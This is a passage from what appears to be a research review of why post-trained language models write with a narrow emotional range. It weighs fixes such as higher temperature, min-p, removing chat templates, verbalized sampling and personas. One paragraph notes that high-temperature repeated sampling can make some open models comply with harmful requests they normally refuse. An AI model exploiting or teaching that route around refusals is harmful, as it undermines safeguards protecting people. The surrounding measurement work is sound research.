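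Matching on correctness also doesn't remove other differences between the answers. A more probable answer may be clearer or better organized, and raters may have rewarded that instead of its familiarity. HelpSteer contains answers to general assistant requests, so the estimates don't show how raters treat an angry story.

### Sharpening and displacement

The two factors in the solution correspond to two ways a model can lose an emotion. The factor π_ref^γ produces *sharpening*, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer without changing their order. The factor exp(r_true/β) can produce *displacement*, which makes one kind of text less likely because training scored it low. Despite its name, r_true includes every preference that isn't about typicality, so it also includes any penalty that raters or judge models give angry prose.

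Suppose a base model answers a prompt with one of four stories: a warm one (50% probability), a neutral one (30%), an angry one (15%) or a bittersweet one (5%). In the first case, training only sharpens this distribution with γ = 2, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the second case, training also multiplies the angry story's weight by e⁻², or about 0.14.

| Story | Base model | Sharpened | Sharpened and displaced | The same at temperature 2 | The same at temperature 4.6 |
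|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 55.2 | 39.2 |
| Neutral | 30 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| Angry | 15 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| Bittersweet | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 14.4 |

If training only sharpened the model, sampling at temperature 2 restores the first column exactly by taking the square roots of the probabilities in the second and rescaling them to sum to 1. The bittersweet story's probability grows by the largest factor, from 0.7% to 5%, because sharpening reduces the rarest answers the most.

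If training also displaced anger, temperature 2 brings it back only to about 6%. The square root turns the penalty of e⁻² into e⁻¹, which still cuts the angry story's weight to 37% of what it should be. A temperature of about 4.6 would get anger back to 15%, but it would also nearly triple the bittersweet story's share relative to the base model, because temperature can't raise anger alone.

The *New Yorker* counts from Li and colleagues look like displacement. Conflict was far more common than neutral narration in the base model's continuations but far rarer in the finished assistant's. Sharpening preserves the order of answers from most to least likely, so it seems unable to fully explain such a large reversal.

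A change in which emotion is most common doesn't quite rule out sharpening, because sharpening preserves the ranking of individual texts but not of the families they belong to. Suppose a base model writes the same calm ending 40% of the time and four different angry endings 15% of the time each, for a total of 60% anger. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them gives the calm ending 64% and each angry one 9%, or 36% together. Anger loses its lead, even though training never penalized it, because its probability was split among four endings. A cleaner test would score the same continuations under the base and the aligned model. Under pure sharpening, the two log-probabilities would fall on one straight line for each prompt, while under displacement the angry continuations would fall below it.

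The timing of the losses is harder to explain by typicality bias, because nearly all of Olmo's loss of conflict came during SFT, which involves no comparison between answers. If the later DPO stage only sharpened the output distribution, and a higher temperature reversed this perfectly, Olmo would return to its SFT checkpoint. Surprise–curiosity would roughly double, to above the human level, but conflict would rise by only about two points, to half the human share. On these figures, a higher temperature looks much more promising for restoring surprise than anger.

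### Why token-by-token sampling falls short

The derivation applies temperature to whole answers, but the software applies it to one token at a time. The results differ because each step rescales only the probabilities of the next token, without accounting for what comes later.

In the example with one calm and four angry endings, suppose the first token decides between calm and angry. After sharpening, that choice is 64% calm to 36% angry. Applying temperature 2 to whole endings would return anger to 60%. Applying it token by token takes the square roots of 64% and 36% at the first step and renormalizes them, which gives anger only 43%. The later choice among the four angry endings doesn't change because they are equally likely, and the first step doesn't account for how many there are.

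Coherence is the larger problem. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a 500-token passage has about a 61% chance of staying on track. At 1% per token, that chance falls below 1%. A temperature that seems harmless in a single sentence can therefore make a story incoherent.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this limit in 14 language models. They call a token valid if it can still lead to an acceptable answer. To find valid tokens, they took candidates from far down the model's ranking, let the model complete the text after each, and had a judge model assess the completions. They measured diversity in general and did not measure emotion specifically.

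In a story task with a Qwen model, valid tokens were mixed in with invalid ones throughout the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so accepting tokens further down the list quickly let in nonsense and only slowly added usable alternatives. Larger models did only slightly better. A cutoff rule such as top-p or min-p sets how far down the list to sample, but it can't skip the invalid tokens above the cutoff. Admitting an angry word that suits the scene may therefore mean also admitting several higher-ranked words that don't.

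The probabilities are also very high for a few valid tokens and then trail off over a long tail. Raising the temperature moves probability away from those few tokens, but much of it goes to invalid tokens in the tail. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved a bound for an idealized case in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. In this case, as the required share of valid text approaches 100%, each point where the text could branch at least halves the fraction of valid answers that the model effectively uses, so less than a thousandth remains after ten such points.

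In another of their experiments, the researchers asked a Llama model for a random US state. At every step, the model ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. When the researchers gave the sampler the number of valid tokens at each step, it produced only valid states and spread them evenly. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p sampling did not achieve both, because none of them could locate the boundary between valid and invalid tokens. In a story, nobody can count the valid next words, and an even spread over all valid stories wouldn't match human writing.

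### What changes when researchers vary the temperature

There is little direct evidence about fiction. Li and colleagues found their gap at temperature 1.2, so a mild increase apparently does not close it. The most relevant experiments test how simulated people show emotion, how models label emotion, and how closely models match a human writer's style.

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) describes a simulated crowd in which a language model decides how each person feels and how they show it. In one test outside the crowd, Durupinar set a person's state to panicked, elated, calm or angry, kept the surroundings harmless, and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite choose a facial expression, a gesture, a vocal sound and a way of moving. Durupinar repeated each combination of state and personality 40 times at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

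For face, gesture and voice, all 40 answers agreed at every temperature. For movement, agreement fell only from 100% to 95% and then 93%. At temperature 0.4, an angry person always frowned if their personality was neurotic and always kept a neutral face if it was stable. The model never picked the angry face, although it was on the list. This may not show a bias against anger, because the prompt described feelings by two numbers, for pleasantness and arousal, and these were similar for anger and panic.

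Personality and setting had far more effect than temperature. In the full simulation, where the temperature stayed at 0.4, the model's decisions showed signs of anger 31% of the time for a crowd of disagreeable people squeezing through a narrow gate, compared with 8% for an average crowd. Other models varied more than Gemini. Pleasantness and arousal ratings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama varied three to eight times as much, and this variation grew with temperature.

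Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, measured how the spread of emotion labels changes with temperature. They took 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each labeled by several people, and had four models label every comment ten times at each of four temperatures. They measured the distance between the human and model label distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

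| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.573 | 0.559 | 0.554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.592 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.471 | 0.457 | 0.454 |

Every model came slightly closer to people as the temperature rose. Most of Qwen's gain came between 0 and 0.3, as one would expect, since the model can give more than one answer once the temperature is above 0. A small classifier trained on GoEmotions had a distance of 0.299, far below that of any of these models.

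The same study provides a rough test of whether the problem is sharpening or displacement. Inoshita and colleagues tried to repair the label distributions afterwards, either by rescaling them with the best single temperature or by correcting each emotion separately for how often the model overused or underused it. With all temperatures pooled, GPT's distance fell from 0.558 to 0.546 with rescaling and to 0.505 with the separate corrections. Llama's fell from 0.584 to 0.572 and 0.518, respectively. The two methods gave nearly equal results for Claude, and the separate corrections made Qwen's distance worse. So for GPT and Llama, the main fault was a preference for particular labels, which no temperature can fix.

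However, these preferences appeared in labeling, and they are the opposite of what aligned models show in writing. GPT, Claude and Llama used the labels "disapproval" and "annoyance" more often than people did and "neutral" less often, whereas aligned models' fiction has too little conflict. The models were also compared with people rather than with base models, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training caused the bias.

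Temperature barely affected style either. For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts in English and Czech and compared the models' continuations with the originals. They scored the texts on established dimensions of style, such as how narrative or informational the language is. They found no systematic difference between temperatures 0 and 1 in either language, and each model's outputs at the two settings were usually very similar. One exception was an older GPT-3.5 model in completion mode, which imitated English style very well at 1 and very badly at 0.

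This result is limited evidence about emotional range. None of the dimensions measures emotion, and the benchmark averages over many texts, so a model's writing could vary more from text to text without changing its score. *Expressing Social Emotions* measured this kind of variation and found that most models' emotion ratings became no more varied, even at the highest temperature that gave coherent answers.

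The crowd, labeling and style experiments also use temperatures no higher than 1. They compare a model's own distribution with narrower versions of it, so they provide little evidence about temperatures of 1.5 or 2. They do show that these models' emotional choices are often so lopsided at the ordinary setting that random sampling adds little variety.

### How chat templates hold the model back

Part of that lopsidedness comes from the format of the conversation. An assistant's software wraps each request in a *chat template*, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model has seen these markers around every example in post-training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) sent the same requests to five small open models with and without the markers to test whether the markers themselves trigger narrow answers.

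Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B continued short everyday stories, the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt was 0.18 with the template and 0.37 without it. One model, asked 1,024 times for a random news item, wrote almost entirely about science with the template, but about sports, health, politics and other subjects without it. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Even putting the plain words "user" and "assistant" around a request made answers much less varied than giving the request alone.

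Yun and colleagues then varied the temperature. Variety increased with temperature in both formats, but much less with the template. They also measured how evenly the model spread its probability at each of the first 50 tokens, and found it less even with the template. This fits the temperature formula. With two options, a temperature of 1.5 raises a 20% chance to 28%, but a 1% chance only to 4.5%. Raising the temperature therefore has less effect when a template makes an early choice nearly certain.

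On story prompts, telling a Llama model to be creative raised its diversity score only from 0.33 to 0.34 with the template in place, while removing the template raised it to 0.48. All these scores measure meaning or topic, so they don't show whether removing the template brings back anger.

However, removing the chat template also makes the model worse at following instructions. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama with a template and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length and format. The model followed 31% of them with the template and 16% without it, compared with 18% for the base model. The drop seems to come from the mismatch with training, because a copy fine-tuned without a template scored 31% on requests without one. But on two of the three story tasks, that copy's output was only slightly more varied than that of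 the model with the template. Users of hosted assistants can rarely remove the template anyway.

### The dispute over min-p

If high temperatures fail because of the tail, a better rule for cutting it might make them usable. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) proposed min-p as such a rule and reported that it beat top-p in both quality and diversity. In the paper's main human study, participants rated creative writing sampled at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

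In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the data and reached the opposite conclusion. The original analysis had left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling with no cutoff, which were a third of the total. It had also pooled all the settings into a single test, including one with top-p at 0.1, which allows the model hardly any choice and puts top-p at a disadvantage. Schaeffer and his coauthors compared min-p with each of the other two methods separately, at each temperature, for quality and for diversity. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After they corrected for running so many tests, it was significantly better in only 1, for quality against plain sampling at temperature 3. In written comments, more participants preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

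The min-p team then ran a second human study with longer reading times, complete stories and different settings. Min-p did better than the other methods in some conditions at temperatures 2 and 3. But its quality and diversity scores in those conditions were both lower than at milder settings, so a writer who wanted the best or most varied stories would have no reason to use them. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. When every method was tuned equally, min-p was generally no better than the others.

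Min-p can limit the damage at temperatures where plain sampling breaks down, and nothing in the reanalysis contradicts that. But the evidence doesn't support the larger claim that min-p gives better or more varied writing overall. Later results from Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't support it either. They tuned each method to maximize diversity while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid. Min-p scored 0.29, top-p 0.25 and the older top-k 0.33, with uncertainties larger than these gaps.

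None of these studies measured emotion, for which the order of the temperature and cutoff steps could matter more than the choice of rule. Take the sharpened model from the invented example, and suppose its next token determines which story it writes: 68.5% warm, 24.7% neutral, 6.2% angry and 0.7% bittersweet. With min-p at 0.1, the cutoff is 6.85%. If the software applies the cutoff first, it removes the angry story, and no later temperature change can restore it. If it applies temperature 2 first, the angry story rises to 15% and the cutoff falls to 5%, so the angry story stays. The original min-p study applied the cutoff first and the follow-up applied the temperature first, so the same nominal settings can give quite different stories.

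### What happens to instructions and refusals

A higher temperature makes a model less likely to follow instructions, for the same reason that it makes text less coherent. A model asked for a 300-word first-person story set in Lisbon can break the instructions at any of several hundred tokens. None of these studies ran a standard instruction-following benchmark across temperatures, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a much smaller task. They asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for short strings of random digits and calculated the exact probability of every valid string at each temperature. As the temperature rose, more of the probability went to invalid outputs, and the effect was larger for longer strings. When the digits also had to add up to a given number, keeping the answers valid reduced diversity even more. Many writing instructions impose a similar constraint, because later sentences have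 to match a name, tense or point of view chosen earlier.

Quality need not fall much at modest settings. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for poems and found that this could be usefully combined with their prompting method. The second min-p study suggests that readers notice the decline in quality at temperatures of 2 or 3, even with a cutoff in place. Raising the temperature can also weaken refusals, since developers mostly train and test them at ordinary settings. Some open models that refuse a harmful request at those settings will comply when someone samples them repeatedly at unusual settings.

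## Asking the model for a distribution of answers

In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several stories, each with a probability, and a program draws one of them. This changes the request rather than how the software picks tokens, which is what raising the temperature changes. The method needs no training and no access to the model's token probabilities, so it works with hosted assistants. It makes plots more varied, but it is unclear whether it also widens emotional range, because its main tests measured differences in meaning.

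### The prompt and the draw

Zhang and colleagues provide a ready-made prompt that tells the model to write five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, sampled at random from the full distribution. The user adds an ordinary request, such as a short story about a bear. The model writes all five stories in one reply, and a program picks one. If the stated probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, a weighted draw picks the first story 40% of the time. A simpler draw gives all five an equal chance.

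A "tails" version asks for unusual responses by requiring every stated probability to be below a threshold, such as 0.10. At that threshold, five probabilities add up to less than 0.5, so the program must rescale them before a weighted draw. Diversity generally rose as the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.001. In the step-by-step variant, the model reasons about the task before writing its five responses. In the multi-turn variant, the user asks for five responses and then for five more in the same conversation.

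The model writes the stated probabilities as part of its answer, and they differ from the probabilities the software uses to pick tokens. If every token in a 200-token story had a probability of one half, the whole story would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A stated probability of 0.10 therefore can't be the chance of that exact text, and makes more sense as a rough guess at how common that kind of story is. The exact definition of probability seems to matter little. The researchers tried seven, including a percentage, a confidence score and a log-likelihood, and none was clearly best overall.

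In the creative-writing tests, the researchers collected 30 texts per prompt, five from each reply, and compared all of them rather than using the probabilities to draw a sample. The probabilities could therefore affect the results only by changing what the model wrote.

### Why it might work

Zhang and colleagues begin their argument for the remedy with an extreme case of the narrowing that typicality bias causes, in which a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. When asked for a joke about coffee, this model always tells the base model's most likely joke. When asked for five jokes, it always gives the same list, but picking one at random gives each joke a 20% chance. If the prompt also asks for each joke's probability, the reply is still fixed, but a pick weighted by those probabilities can make some jokes more likely than others.

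If yᵢ is the i-th answer in the reply and pᵢ is its stated probability, the chance of ending up with answer y is

P(y) = Σ pᵢ · 1[yᵢ = y]

The last factor is 1 when the i-th answer is y and 0 otherwise. If the reply lists every answer the base model could give, with the base model's probability for each, then drawing from the list reproduces the base model's distribution exactly. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, the chance of drawing each answer is also off by at most ε.

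This proves that a reply could contain the base model's distribution, not that an aligned model will write one. The proof also needs a complete list, which is possible for US states but not for stories. If the five listed stories hold a share s of the base model's probability, the total variation distance between a draw from the list and the base model is at least 1 − s. For whole stories, s is practically zero. The argument can apply to fiction only if each story stands for a kind of story, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

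The direct evidence that models state accurate probabilities comes from an easy case. Zhang and colleagues asked two models for all possible answers to "Name a US state", with probabilities, and averaged ten replies. They compared the result with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. When the models named one state at a time, GPT-4.1 scored 14.9 and Claude 4 Sonnet 16.2. A plain list of all the states, with equal weights, scored 0.44. The stated probabilities scored 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet. That is a close match, although RedPajama is only a stand-in for the models' own training data. A model may also know which states people mention most without having comparable knowledge of stories.

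A more serious gap is that the argument doesn't account for displacement. If training penalized angry stories, the same trained model still writes all five candidates, and the argument doesn't explain how asking for five would undo the penalty's effect.

In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for convincing but incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, which training presumably discourages. When asked for one solution at a time, the model wrote an incorrect one only 34% of the time, compared with 89% with the step-by-step variant. But a school problem usually has one right answer, so asking for several different solutions makes wrong ones hard to avoid, whereas asking for five stories doesn't force any of them to be angry.

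### Results in creative writing

The main tests used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. To measure diversity, the researchers converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between embeddings for the same prompt. Verbalized sampling multiplied this score by 1.6 to 2.1 compared with ordinary prompting. A Claude model judged quality against a fixed rubric.

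For stories, averaging the paper's separate results for nine models gives these scores out of 100:

| Method | Diversity | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| One story per request | 22.3 | 59.7 |
| Plain list of five | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Verbalized sampling | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| Step-by-step variant | 38.2 | 57.4 |
| Multi-turn variant | 36.0 | 59.0 |

Much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once. A plain list, without probabilities, achieves 59% of the standard method's gain for stories, 66% for poems and 85% for jokes. For poems by OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a plain list scored slightly higher than verbalized sampling. One likely reason lists work so well is that a model writing its third story has the first two in its context and can avoid repeating them.

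Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that lists work well. Of the prompting methods they compared, asking for all the answers in one prompt gave the most diverse sets. Their study shows how a diversity score can reward weak writing. On a set of real user requests, the highest-scoring of 18 open models was one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters. It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, but its average quality was lower than that of a model picked at random for each request.

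In stories, human raters saw a clearer advantage from the probabilities. They rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with 30 pairs per method for each kind of writing.

| Kind of writing | One per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For stories, the plain list made almost no difference. But the raters compared the stories by plot and the poems by rhythm and imagery, and nobody asked them whether the texts differed in feeling.

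The standard method increased variety but lowered story quality by about 5 to 7 points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B. It made little difference to quality for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. A judge model biased toward conventional writing could overstate such losses. Diversity increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller models from the same families.

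### Which stage of post-training it undoes

Zhang and colleagues tested where verbalized sampling restores lost variety using Tulu 3, a model family built on Llama 3.1 with a saved checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4 for diversity in poems. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 from SFT onward. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting.

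With verbalized sampling, Tulu still lost about a third of the base model's diversity during SFT, but almost no more during preference training. In Li and colleagues' study, Olmo lost most of its conflict during SFT and most of its surprise during DPO. If emotions followed the same pattern as Tulu's diversity scores, verbalized sampling, like a higher temperature, would restore surprise better than anger. This is only a guess, since it combines two model families and two measures.

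When the researchers varied the temperature, verbalized sampling still gave a better combination of diversity and quality than ordinary prompting or asking for a plain list.

### New plots with the same feeling

Zhang and colleagues' examples include short stories beginning "Without a goodbye,". With ordinary prompting, all three printed stories open with the disappearance of a woman called Elara, whose side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories differ. In one, the narrator's oldest friend emails to say he has moved to Patagonia. In another, the last star in the universe goes out, and in a third, the music stops in a club because the DJ has collapsed behind the turntables.

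The plots have almost nothing in common, but all three are about sudden loss. The narrator of the email story is hurt and bewildered, the last observer of the stars is alone, and the dancers are in shock. Nobody is furious with the friend who left or relieved, although the same opening would suit a story about a woman changing the locks after a bad husband has gone, or a comedy about guests escaping a dull party. An embedding probably places Patagonia, a dying star and a nightclub far apart because their subjects differ.

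The opening suggests loss, which makes this a hard test. Other examples in the paper are more encouraging. For "He was still in the building", ordinary prompting produced three detectives hunting a suspect. Verbalized sampling produced a frightened man in a library, a scientist trying to contain a disaster, and an old man wandering contentedly through his memories, which is a real change of register. When asked for jokes about drinking, the model moved from one harmless pun about atoms to darker jokes, such as "I'm on a whiskey diet. I've lost three days already."

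But the three alternatives printed for "Are there children?" are all ominous: a mystery about hungry children told by an AI, a message on a subway wall, and a drone strike. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often the register changes. Finding out would require applying the emotion measures described earlier to all 30 texts for each prompt.

### Donors who refuse

The most emotionally interesting results come from simulated conversations. Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which one person tries to persuade another to donate up to $2 of a task payment to the charity Save the Children. A language model played the potential donor, with a persona matched to a real participant, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. At each turn, the donor model wrote several possible replies and a program picked one.

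In one printed dialogue, produced with ordinary prompting, the donor gives $1 and then exchanges thanks and good wishes for several turns. In another, produced with verbalized sampling, the donor complains about low wages and says that not being able to spare $5 "feels bad". The donor offers 10 cents, then decides to keep the whole payment because money for groceries is tight. The conversation ends with a bitter remark about having to choose between feeding one's own children and other people's. The second donor expresses resentment, guilt and sympathy in a few lines, which is much closer to mixed emotion than the first donor's politeness.

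The only measurements are of donation amounts and language. A standard measure of the gap between simulated and human donation amounts (0 is a perfect match) averaged 0.390 with ordinary prompting and 0.287 with a plain list. The better version of verbalized sampling, which left the number of replies to the model and chose among them with equal probability, scored 0.198. A version that always produced five replies and used the stated probabilities scored 0.246. Because the two versions differ in both respects, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities, but it gives no sign that they helped.

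The improvement was also mostly in the overall spread of the simulated donations. The model was barely better at predicting which people would give, and its average error for individual conversations fell only from 0.649 to 0.625.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

An aligned model may be able to describe a distribution that it cannot sample from, and verbalized sampling relies on this difference. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for a random number from 1 to 100, 78% of the answers were 42. With 42 excluded, 52% were 37.

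The researchers tried eight prompts that asked for one outcome per call, including some with step-by-step reasoning. The resulting answers had an average total variation distance from the target of between 0.43 and 0.52. Two prompts that asked the model to describe the distribution reached 0.03. A higher temperature would not close this gap. For some targets, one answer was so dominant that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and GPT-4o's maximum is 2.

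These tests overstate how well the model can describe a distribution, because the prompt had already given it the numbers and it only had to repeat them. A survey test is more informative because the model had to estimate the answers itself. On 100 questions from US opinion polls, the average distance from the real results was 0.46 for answers from simulated people and 0.22 for a single request for the distribution. Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between their request and verbalized sampling on these questions.

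The same gap appears in newer models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses with people's choices in economic games and answers to a personality survey. They either asked a model for individual responses and pooled them, or asked it once for the population's distribution. They measured the average distance that responses would have to move for the model and human distributions to match, on a 0–100 scale for the games and a five-point scale for the survey.

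| Model | Games, pooled responses | Games, stated distribution | Survey, pooled responses | Survey, stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The three general-purpose models describe people two to four times as accurately as they imitate them. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, imitates people more accurately than it describes them. Huang and colleagues found the same contrast more broadly between general-purpose models and models trained on human behavior. This suggests that the weakness in imitation comes from how developers train assistants, not from language models as such.

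Post-training seems to make sampling worse. In an older Olmo family, Jang and colleagues found that the average distance from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. The base models they tested were better samplers than the post-trained ones, but still not good.

Prompting alone does little for a model that has to do its own sampling. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. It could usually state the distribution correctly, but the best training-free method they tried removed only 19% of the sampling error. Larger untrained models did no better.

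Further training reduced the probability of heads to 4.1%. For this, Arabi and colleagues generated a group of answers and rewarded each one by

A = 2(q − p)

where q is the target share of that answer and p is its share among the other answers in the group. If 20% of stories should be angry and only 10% of the others are, an angry story would earn 0.2. The method needs a limited set of outcomes, which a short list of registers could provide, but the researchers tested it on numbers, opinions and similar choices, not on fiction.

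These problems don't rule out verbalized sampling when the answers are short, because the model can describe the distribution and ordinary software can draw from it at random. Stories are harder because a model can't describe a distribution over stories without writing some, and it writes them with all its usual tendencies.

### Asking for a distribution of registers

Asking about registers before asking for a story would get around part of this problem. There are too many possible stories to list, but a short list can cover the main registers. The user could ask what share of human authors would write this story as angry, frightened, comic, grieving, relieved or bittersweet, and require the shares to add up to 100%. A program would draw one register, and a second request would ask for a single story in it. The chance of any story would then be

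P(story) = Σ P(r) · P(story | r)

where the sum runs over the registers r.

Given the prompt "Without a goodbye," the model might state 40% grief, 20% anger, 15% relief, 15% bittersweet and 10% comedy. Someone who wanted twenty stories could then request eight, four, three, three and two, in that order, instead of drawing each register at random. The model should not choose the register each time, because it might pick grief for all twenty, just as GPT-4o kept picking 42.

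Splitting the request also shows where a failure comes from. If the stated shares contain too little anger, the description is wrong, and a user with counts from comparable human fiction can use those instead. If the shares look right but the angry stories are mild, the model is failing to write anger, and drawing emotions differently won't fix that. Bittersweet needs its own entry in the list, because drawing grief for one story and joy for another doesn't mix them in one passage.

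Zhang and colleagues did not test this two-step request, and the survey and game results support only the first step. They show that models can describe how people's answers vary, so models could plausibly make a reasonable estimate of registers, but they don't show that the estimate would be right for fiction.

### Training a second model to write the prompts

Verbalized sampling uses one fixed prompt for every request. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to write new guidance, called a *primer*, for each request. A second model receives the request with the primer and writes the answer. Training changes only the model that writes the primers.

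During training, the priming model writes several primers for a request and the answering model responds several times to each. A primer gets a high reward if its answers are good and differ from one another, from the answers to other primers, and from what the answering model would normally write. Each of these criteria is scored and the scores are multiplied, so one score near zero makes the whole reward small.

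On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the researchers generated 64 answers per request and counted those that were novel, good and distinct from one another. Creative priming produced 22.8 on average, while two methods that trained the answering model directly produced 16.4 and 7.6. With the primers, four commercial models that played no part in the training produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality scores.

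These results again concern meaning, not emotion, and the reward could discourage some emotions. Albalak and colleagues measure quality with a reward model. If that model gives angry or bleak stories low scores, multiplying by quality will train the priming model to avoid them, however different they are from the usual answer. Adding emotional variety to the reward would help only if the quality score didn't cancel it out.

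### Accuracy and refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested whether verbalized sampling makes models less accurate or less safe. On 300 factual questions, the answer with the highest stated probability was correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for ordinary prompting. But the full procedure draws an answer at random and would sometimes pick a less probable one, so this result doesn't apply to it. Verbalized sampling is better suited to requests with many acceptable answers.

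Even for those requests, a few answers are wrong. When the researchers asked questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state, 96% of the models' answers were valid, compared with almost 100% for ordinary prompting. But the models covered 67% of the correct answers instead of 10%. This is the paper's closest test of instruction-following, though the instructions are much simpler than a typical story request.

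To test safety, the researchers gave 353 harmful requests to six models. The models refused 98.2% of the requests with ordinary prompting, 97.5% with verbalized sampling and 97.2% with a plain list. The drop for verbalized sampling is about three requests out of 353, less than the reported uncertainty. When asked how to start a forest fire, a model produced several differently worded refusals.

Every request in that test was harmful, so it can't show whether verbalized sampling makes a model more willing to write dark but harmless fiction. The method also costs more and takes longer, because the model writes five stories for a user who wants one.

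## Personas and explicit emotional instructions

Requesting a story in a randomly chosen register helps only if the model can write in that register when asked. The two usual ways to ask are naming the emotion and giving the model a character to play. Neither requires training or access to token probabilities, and both can produce anger or fear that the model rarely writes unprompted. But they widen emotional range only when the requests vary, and models tend to play each character in one predictable way.

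"Persona prompting" can mean any of four techniques. For a complaint to an airline about a lost suitcase, they would look like this:

- Naming an emotion: "Write an angry complaint."
- Assigning a character: "You are Ruth, a retired judge who travels a lot."
- Describing a situation that would cause the emotion: the suitcase holds a wedding dress, the wedding is tomorrow, and the agent has just asked for the booking number a third time.
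- Drawing from a varied set of characters: a program picks a different traveler for each complaint, such as an exhausted parent, an amused student or a man who hates confrontation.

Naming an emotion in the prompt sets the register, but the model has to invent a reason for the emotion and may overdo the signs of it. Ruth's biography doesn't specify an emotion, so the model can make her as polite as any assistant. The missing wedding dress gives her a reason to be angry without requiring her to be. Drawing travelers from a set of personas varies the emotion across complaints, provided the personas differ in how they react and not just in age and job.

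### One persona or many

Suppose an assistant's replies to bad news are calm 85% of the time, and angry, afraid and sad 5% of the time each. The table shows how different personas might change these percentages.

| Prompt | Calm | Angry | Afraid | Sad | Effective number of emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| One angry persona | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Four personas with different jobs, pooled | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 |
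| Four personas with different tempers, pooled | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 4.0 |

The angry persona shifts the replies from calm to angry without making them more varied. Using four characters widens the range if they have different tempers, but not if they have different jobs and all stay calm. When the tempers differ, the pooled replies have an entropy of 2 bits, of which 0.85 come from variety within each character and 1.15 from differences between characters, which a single persona can't provide.

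Each character in the last row is still a stereotype, because the angry one is angry 85% of the time. The theory of typicality bias may explain this. Its formula for the trained model applies to each prompt separately, and a persona is part of the prompt, so adding one replaces one sharpened distribution with another. If a base model would usually make an angry traveler shout, but sometimes turn icily polite or laugh in disbelief, the sharpened model makes the traveler shout even more often. In an extreme case from Durupinar's crowd experiments, an angry, neurotic person frowned every time.

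### Naming the emotion

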